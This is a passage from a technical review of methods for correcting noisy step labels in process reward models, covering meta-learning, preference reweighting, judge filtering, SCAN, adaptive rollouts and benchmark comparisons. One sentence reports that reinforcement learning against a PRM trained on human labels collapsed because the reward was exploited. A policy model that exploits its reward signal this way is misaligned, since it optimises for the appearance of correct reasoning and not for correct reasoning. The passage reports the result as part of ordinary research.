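A program that passes its tests has usually executed all its functions, so the pass is evidence for each of them. Checking the final answer of a mathematical solution doesn't execute its steps. Suppose a solution has three steps, each correct with probability 0.8, and one in five faulty solutions still reaches the right answer. A right answer then raises the probability that the first step is correct from 0.80 to 0.93, whereas it would raise it to 1 if no faulty solution reached the right answer. If half of the faulty solutions do, it rises only to 0.87. A wrong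 answer lowers the probability to 0.59 in every case. Relying on answer checks therefore weakens the evidence from right answers, the more informative of the two outcomes, especially on hard problems, where right answers often come with faulty steps.

#### Adding human step labels

A few human step labels in the clean set would address several of these problems, because they define the target as correctness and put unfinished solutions into the upper level. In the example with partial programs $a$ and $b$, suppose a programmer marks one main function with the features $(1, 1)$ as correct. The clean-set loss then depends on the label of $b$ and pushes that label from 0.25 toward 1, along with the labels of all main functions that the PRM represents the same way.

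The argument about free labels still applies, so the exact optimum would now be equivalent to training on the outcomes and the human labels alone. With 200 human labels and 10,000 adjustable ones, the upper level could fit the 200 without improving the rest. Some human labels should therefore be held out for testing.

Mathematics is a good place to try this because PRM800K already exists. A small part of it could serve as the clean set for correcting Monte Carlo labels, and another part as the test set. This would also avoid using final answers as evidence about steps.

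### Learning without clean labels

Two recent methods use no clean labels. STCT, an image-classification method by Wang and colleagues, randomly splits the noisy training set into two halves. It fits a linear model to one half and adjusts that half's labels until the model's predictions match the noisy labels of the other half. Then it splits the data again and repeats. Between rounds of correction, it retrains the image features on the labels it identifies as most reliable.

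Noisy labels can be used to compare classifiers if the errors are random enough. Suppose there are two classes and 30% of labels are flipped. A classifier that is right on a fraction $a$ of the images agrees with the noisy labels on $0.3 + 0.4a$ of them, so the better of two classifiers also agrees more often. Wang and colleagues prove for any number of classes that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. They assume that the chance of each error depends only on the true class, not on the particular image, and that the correct label remains the most common one in every class.

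The noisy half must also be large. By their second theorem, 25,000 noisy labels are enough to estimate a classifier's error on the noisy distribution to within one percentage point, with at least 98% probability. This guarantee requires the classifier to be chosen beforehand, so it does not cover one whose training labels were adjusted to match those same 25,000 labels.

On CIFAR-10, correcting labels with the noisy half worked better than with the usual clean set of 1,000 images, and about as well as with 1,500 to 3,000 clean images. With 80% noise, the full method produced labels that were 96.9% accurate, compared with 90.3% without retraining the features. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, the classifier reached 76.0% accuracy, only 0.2 points above Meta Label Correction, but that method used clean data.

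Errors in Monte Carlo labels depend on the problem and on the policy model's weaknesses, which violates the first assumption. If the twenty main functions all have the label 0.25, a random split puts about ten in each half. The model trained on one half then predicts 0.25 for those in the other half, which matches their existing labels, so the labels don't change.

For the success chance, soft labels don't need the theorem. A soft label $\hat y$ from $K$ rollouts equals the success chance $p$ on average, so a PRM that gives a new partial solution the score $f$ has an expected squared error of

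$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \hat y)^2\big] = (f - p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

The last term is the same for every PRM. With enough held-out Monte Carlo labels, a developer can therefore tell which PRM predicts success chances best, even if some problems are much harder than others. These labels also cover unfinished programs, which *FunPRM*'s clean set does not. But correcting the training labels to match the held-out labels would probably add little to ordinary training, since both sets of labels estimate the same success chances with the same kind of sampling error.

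#### Recovering clean preferences from noisy ones

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) study preference labels rather than step labels in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which a person has labeled as better. Some of these labels are wrong, so they train a small network to set how much each pair counts.

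Their main theorem states when weights can undo the noise completely. For a given pair, let $\eta$ be the true probability that people prefer the first response and $q$ the probability that the noisy label favours it. Ordinary training learns the log-odds of $q$. Giving labels for the first response the weight $g^+$ and labels for the second the weight $g^-$ changes the result to

$$\log \frac{q}{1-q} + \log \frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

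This equals the log-odds of $\eta$ if the weights have the right ratio, which is about 3.9 for $\eta = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$. Qu and colleagues prove that an ideal upper level finds this ratio.

The ideal conditions require an upper level that uses the true preference probabilities, unlimited data, and weights and a model that can adapt to every pair separately. Every pair must also have some chance of entering both the training set and the clean set. *FunPRM* cannot meet this last condition because unfinished programs never enter its clean set.

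Like the argument about step labels, the theorem relies on the weights being able to turn any $q$ into any other probability. The optimum therefore does not depend on the noisy labels. It recovers the truth because the upper level already contains the truth for every pair.

The theorem suggests a more flexible form of reweighting for PRMs, with separate weights for successful and failed rollouts. If two of eight rollouts succeed, a single weight for the whole step leaves its label at 0.25. Separate weights could give the step any label between 0 and 1, and a label of 0.9 would require giving successes 27 times the weight of failures. This would not work for a step with no successful rollouts, and it amounts to label correction.

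In practice, Qu and colleagues replace the true preferences with a consistency test. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and train the weights so that the model's preference on the reworded prompt matches its own confident preference on the original. The theorem does not cover this substitute. Even when the model was trained on preference data without added noise, its confident preferences matched the dataset's labels only 82.7% of the time on a summarization task and 75.6% on a dialogue task.

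They compared this method with a version whose upper level used clean pairs, 256 for summaries and 512 for dialogue. The base model was Llama-2-7B, and GPT-5.1 judged its responses to 800 prompts against those of ordinary DPO. A score of 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses, and 2 means winning every comparison:

| Task | Labels flipped | With clean pairs | With the consistency test |
|---|---|---|---|
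| Summaries | 20% | 1.414 | 1.476 |
| Summaries | 30% | 1.524 | 1.526 |
| Summaries | 40% | 1.529 | 1.495 |
| Dialogue | 20% | 1.410 | 1.449 |
| Dialogue | 30% | 1.590 | 1.608 |
| Dialogue | 40% | 1.229 | 1.240 |

The consistency test scored higher in five of six settings, but by margins that chance could explain. Qu and colleagues suggest that so few clean pairs may not represent the full range of preferences. The clean pairs also included some wrong labels, since they kept the original labels unless three language models all judged them wrong. The learned weights separated good labels from flipped ones well at 20% noise on summaries (averaging 0.72 and 0.33), but barely at 40% noise on dialogue (0.52 and 0.50).

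A similar test for a PRM could rename the variables in a partial program and require the same score. The test might reduce the effect of random errors, but it would miss errors that similar steps share. A PRM that has learned to score the twenty main functions at 0.25 would probably give them the same score after renaming, so it would pass the test.

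## Correcting step labels without a meta-objective

Other methods improve a PRM's step labels without a clean set or an upper-level objective. They use the PRM's own scores, the completing model's success rate on the whole problem, extra rollouts, a language model's analysis of the rollouts, or a language model's assessment of each step.

Two examples of label errors help compare these methods. The first is a false positive, the wrong first step about the pens. Two of eight rollouts corrected the mistake, so the step's soft label is 0.25 and its hard label is 1, but both should be 0. Suppose the solution continues with "20 − 7 = 13", and no rollout from there succeeds. The second is a false negative, a correct first step in an olympiad problem that the completing model solves in only 5% of attempts. All eight rollouts fail, so both labels are 0, but they should be 1.

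### Discounting repaired rollouts

Xie and colleagues start with the false positives. A judge, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads every rollout that reached the right answer and decides whether a later step explicitly corrects step $t$. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With $R_t^{(k)} = 1$ for a rollout that repairs the step and 0 otherwise, the hard label becomes

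$$\tilde y_t = \max_k\; \mathbb{1}\{a^{(k)} = a^*\}\,\big(1 - R_t^{(k)}\big)$$

Both lucky rollouts in the pens problem replaced 7 with 12, so the judge should discount them and lower the label from 1 to 0. Li and colleagues suspected that isolated successes often come from such repairs, and the judge can check this because it reads the rollouts. The olympiad step keeps its label of 0 because the judge can only lower labels.

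The judge raised label accuracy, measured against the human labels in PRM800K, from 66.5% to 69.3% for the completing model that produced the training data. The gain was largest for a general 7-billion-parameter completing model, whose label accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2%, or to 71.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

The paper's own figures suggest that the judge is not the high-precision filter the paper calls it. For the completion model used for the training data, F1 rose from 0.671 to 0.729. A judge that only lowers labels can produce this rise if F1 measures the detection of wrong steps. In that case, the judge changed about 11% of all labels, correctly for 7% of steps and incorrectly for 4%, so roughly two in five of its changes turned a correct step into a negative example.

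### Replacing labels with the PRM's own scores

The second stage, noise-aware iterative training, is meant for the remaining errors, especially false negatives. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the judged labels, score all the training steps with it, and replace every label that differs too much from the score. If $r_i^{(k)}$ is the PRM's score for partial solution $i$ in round $k$, the new label is

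$$\tilde y_i^{(k+1)} = \begin{cases} r_i^{(k)} & \text{if } \big|r_i^{(k)} - \tilde y_i^{(k)}\big| > \delta \\ \tilde y_i^{(k)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then train again on the new labels. The threshold $\delta$ is 0.3 in the first round, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third. If the PRM scores the olympiad step 0.9 because it has seen similar steps with positive labels, the label rises from 0 to 0.9. If the PRM scores it 0.1, the label stays at 0.

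The training data contain 128,000 solutions with about a million steps. The table gives the average F1 on *ProcessBench* and the accuracy in Best-of-8 selection with a 14-billion-parameter policy model, for which majority voting scores 75.8%:

| Labels | *ProcessBench* F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After the judge | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After three rounds of replacement | 57.4 | 75.9 |

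(The accuracies printed beside the F1 scores imply about 47 for the middle row, so the judge's share of the gain may be somewhat larger.)

#### Confirming the PRM's own mistakes

A PRM that rewrites its own training labels could just reinforce its existing predictions. Xie and colleagues argue that few labels are still wrong after the judge's corrections, so when the PRM's score strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the score. Their own check weakens this argument, since 31% of the judged labels on PRM800K still differed from the human labels. The share may be lower in the training data, because PRM800K has unusually many convincing wrong solutions.

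The rule works by making similar steps agree. Suppose the PRM cannot distinguish twenty correct steps, fifteen labeled 1 and five labeled 0, and learns their average, 0.75. In the first round, the five labels of 0 become 0.75, which raises the average to 0.94. The second round changes nothing, and the third raises the average to 0.98. The rule has repaired the five errors because most of the labels were right. If fifteen of the labels had been 0 and five had been 1, the same three rounds would have lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.02. Errors scattered among similar steps therefore tend to disappear, while errors shared by most of them get worse.

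F1 against the experts' labels in *ProcessBench* rose with every round, from 64.3 to 77.9 on GSM8K and from 48.5 to 64.6 on MATH. It is less clear whether the rounds repaired false negatives. On OlympiadBench, where such errors should be common, the PRM recognised 61.2% of flawless solutions after the judge and 60.5% after the three rounds. The share of faulty solutions in which it found the error rose from 22.5% to 35.8%. Fewer false alarms on early steps could account for some of that rise, as could better detection of mistakes.

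The paper's example of a repaired false negative is no clearer. The PRM trained on raw labels scored a correct conversion from base 3 at 40.3 out of 100, and the final PRM scored it at 89.1. But the PRM trained only on the judge's labels had already scored it at 90.6.

Evidence from a different model could reduce the danger. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares rewards for training a small language model without an answer key. Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 1.5 points. Rewarding agreement with other models raised it by 4.5 points, close to the 5.5 gained by rewarding agreement with the true answers. The paper attributes the difference to systematic errors that a model's repeated answers share. In a second set of results, however, the two rewards performed about equally. In the work of Xie and colleagues,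 the judge, the completing model and the PRM all come from the Qwen2.5 family, so their errors may overlap.

### Adjusting for the completing model's ability

In SCAN, Ding and colleagues use the completing model's success rate on the whole problem to judge how far to trust its rollouts. They call this rate self-confidence, although it measures correct answers rather than stated certainty. If the model gives $N$ complete answers to question $q$,

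$$SC(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{a^{(j)} = a^*\}$$

They use 64 or 128 answers per question, then build the training set in three steps:

1. Take solutions with correct final answers from high-confidence questions and label all their steps as correct, without any rollouts.
2. Take solutions with wrong answers from questions above a confidence threshold. Run eight rollouts per step, from the first step until no rollout succeeds. That step is the predicted error.
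3. For the predicted error and the two steps before it, divide the soft label by the self-confidence and cap the result at 1. Give earlier steps their hard labels.

The third step is necessary because completing models often repair a mistake at first and fail only a step or two later. In the solution about the pens, the predicted error is "20 − 7 = 13", but the real error is one step earlier. If the model solves this easy question in 95% of attempts, the wrong step gets the label 0.25/0.95 = 0.26 instead of 1. Dividing by self-confidence also makes weak and strong completing models more comparable. If a model solves the question in only half of its attempts, a step with a soft label of 0.25 gets 0.5.

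Division cannot correct the false negative, because dividing zero still gives zero. SCAN would exclude it, because the model's 5% success rate presumably falls below the threshold. This avoids a wrong label but also removes hard problems from the training data.

Ding and colleagues estimate that SCAN reduced the share of labels that misplaced the first error from 56.2% to 19.1% for a Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for a Qwen model. A PRM trained on 101,000 samples from a completing model of only 1.5 billion parameters reached an F1 of 56.8. Adding 97,000 samples from two other models raised this to 59.1, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K. The paper reports a gain of 39.2 points, but this is relative to the base model prompted to find errors, which scored 19.9, rather than to a PRM trained on raw Monte Carlo labels.

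The larger SCAN model also has a weakness on hard problems that the average does not show. On OlympiadBench, it located 44.2% of errors, compared with 35.7% for the PRM trained on human labels. But it recognised only 47.8% of error-free solutions, while the human-label PRM recognised 87.3%.

SCAN can't catch a mistake in a solution that reaches the correct answer. If the written solution itself had corrected 7 to 12 and reached 8 euros, SCAN would have labeled every step as correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a large critic model. They used the consensus filter to combine their labels with those of a 32-billion-parameter judge and got an F1 of 60.8, compared with 52.5 for the same filter on raw Monte Carlo labels.

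### Spending rollouts where they are needed

Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, reduce sampling error by varying the number of rollouts. Their adaptive Monte Carlo search begins with six rollouts from each partial solution and sorts them into three groups by length and by how probable the model found its own text. For each group, it computes a Wilson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that also works for small samples. If a group has $n$ rollouts and a success rate of $\hat p$, half the interval's width is

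$$\frac{z}{1 + z^2/n}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

where $z$ sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The method keeps adding rollouts until the combined uncertainty falls below 0.1 or the total reaches 32. The label is an average of the groups' success rates, weighted by their sizes, which is the same as the overall share of successful rollouts. The groups therefore affect only when sampling stops. A separate rule decides which partial solutions to extend, favouring little-explored ones early in the search and promising ones later.

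Steps with estimates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20.0 rollouts on average, while those below 0.2 received 6.9 and those above 0.8 received 7.1. Earlier methods often used 16 rollouts for every step.

More rollouts would not remove either example error. The label for the pens would settle near the true success rate of about 0.25, and the label for the olympiad step would at best rise slightly above 0. Stopping early can even create errors. A step with a true success rate of 0.2 fails six times in a row 26% of the time, but sixteen times in a row only 3% of the time. After six failures in a row, the 95% confidence interval still has a half-width of almost 0.2, so an average of seven rollouts implies a looser standard.

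Ma and colleagues test their PRM by how well it guides other models. When it chose among four solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it averaged 23.4% over four benchmarks, compared with 20.9% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. The PRMs it was compared with were trained on different problems and solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptive sampling. Ma and colleagues also list MATH500 as a source of training problems and use it as a test, which could inflate the PRM's MATH500 score.

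### Learning from a language model's opinion

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use no rollouts, step labels or final answers. They insert a "+" or "−" after each step of a solution and read off the probabilities that a language model gives these marks. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

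$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Suppose the probabilities of "+" after three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, higher than for step 1, step 3 or no error.

The method scores several solutions jointly, so the marks on earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. Gadetsky and colleagues then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM to choose error positions with a high joint score. This too is self-training, because the same language model supplies the scores and the starting point for the PRM. The language model's mistakes can reinforce one another. For example, the joint score became spuriously high when all solutions had the same error position, whether or not that position was right. Gadetsky and colleagues correct for this and add a term that rewards the PRM for spreading out its predictions.

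A language model can judge a solution without finishing it. It would probably reject "4 + 3 = 7" as the price of four pens. It could also accept the olympiad step without being able to solve the problem, but only if it understands the step.

The unsupervised PRM outperformed the same 14-billion-parameter model judging each solution separately, with F1 rising from 49.8 to 58.3 on GSM8K and from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. In Best-of-8 selection, it averaged 60.1%, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions. It was also harder to exploit as a reward. With one 7-billion-parameter policy model, reinforcement learning against the PRM trained on human labels collapsed within 50 iterations, while training with the unsupervised PRM ran to the end. With another policy model, both runs eventually failed.

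### Data, cost and remaining errors

Unlike these methods, meta-learned correction can change a step's label based on the outcomes of other finished solutions. It would correct the two example errors only if the PRM scored failed solutions similar to the step about the pens too high and successful solutions similar to the olympiad step too low. Including solutions by a stronger model could therefore help correct a false negative, even if the completing model never succeeds.

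| Method | Evidence needed | Wrong step about the pens | Correct olympiad step | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of repaired rollouts | Reference answers, judge model | Corrected to 0 | Stays at 0 | Up to 8 million rollouts to read |
| Replacement by PRM scores | Current labels | Lowered if similar steps have low labels | Raised if similar steps have high labels | Four training stages |
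| SCAN | Reference answers | Lowered to 0.26 | Left out | 374.5 GPU-hours for 197,000 samples |
| Adaptive search | Reference answers | Stays near 0.25 | Stays near 0 | Four GPUs for about a week, for 200,000 samples |
| Unsupervised PRM | Capable language model | Probably rejected | Accepted if the model understands it | 44 GPU-hours of training |
| Meta-learned correction | Outcomes of finished solutions | Depends on similar finished solutions | Depends on similar finished solutions | Four or five pairs of passes per batch |

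The costs cover different parts of the work and different hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

Which error matters more depends on how the PRM is used. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that false positives do more harm in search and reinforcement learning. Accepting a wrong step leads the policy model into incorrect reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one means more searching. On that view, the judge's bias toward lower labels is reasonable, even if some of its changes are wrong.

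### Comparing scores across papers

*ProcessBench* is the closest thing to a common measure for these methods, but it is demanding. A PRM that accepts each correct step with an independent probability of 0.95 recognises only about 60% of flawless ten-step solutions as correct. In faulty solutions, the PRM's scores after the first error don't count.

Results from different papers are hard to rank even on this benchmark. PRMs trained on uncorrected Monte Carlo labels have F1 scores from about 22 to 40, depending on the data and base model. The difference between 57.4 for noise-aware training and 59.1 for SCAN is therefore weak evidence that SCAN's correction is better. *DreamPRM-Code* and *FunPRM* cannot be ranked against these methods because Zhang and colleagues do not measure step-level error detection.

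Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, provide a more direct comparison, using Math-Shepherd as the training set. Besides raw labels and SCAN, they test three earlier methods. OmegaPRM finds errors by tree search, PQM learns to rank steps, and ImplicitPRM derives step scores from a model trained on final outcomes. Their own method, LCA, also learns from final outcomes alone. The last column averages Best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 over three policy models and three values of $N$:

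| Method | F1, Llama 3B | F1, Qwen 7B | Best-of-N, Qwen 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Monte Carlo labels | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| SCAN | 25.9 | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| OmegaPRM | 25.3 | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| ImplicitPRM | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| LCA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |

SCAN raises the Qwen model's F1 by only 1.3 points, to 29.1, which is about half the 59.1 that Ding and colleagues report. Much of SCAN's original advantage may therefore have come from its choice of questions and solutions rather than its relabeling.

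LCA is especially relevant to meta-learned correction because it uses the same kind of evidence, the outcomes of finished solutions, without storing any step labels. Its PRM gives every partial solution an error probability $p_t$ and combines them into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Steps that look wrong get more weight. When Jia and colleagues used only the highest error probability instead, the PRM turned into an ORM that gave meaningful scores only at the last step. They prove that, for a small enough $\alpha$, the ideal PRM under this loss identifies every partial solution correctly, provided that correct partial solutions appear often enough in fully correct solutions. A correct olympiad step that never leads to a right answer violates this condition. Another assumption, that a right answer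 means every step was right, fails when a solution repairs an earlier mistake. They chose $\alpha$ using human labels from the MATH part of *ProcessBench*, so the method still relies on some step-level supervision.

Two other papers compare label sources more narrowly. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) favours steps that move a model toward the reference answer, and reports a higher F1 than Monte Carlo labels give. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on automatically generated labels had a very low F1, and a PRM with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result. None of these comparisons includes noise-aware iterative training or meta-learned correction.
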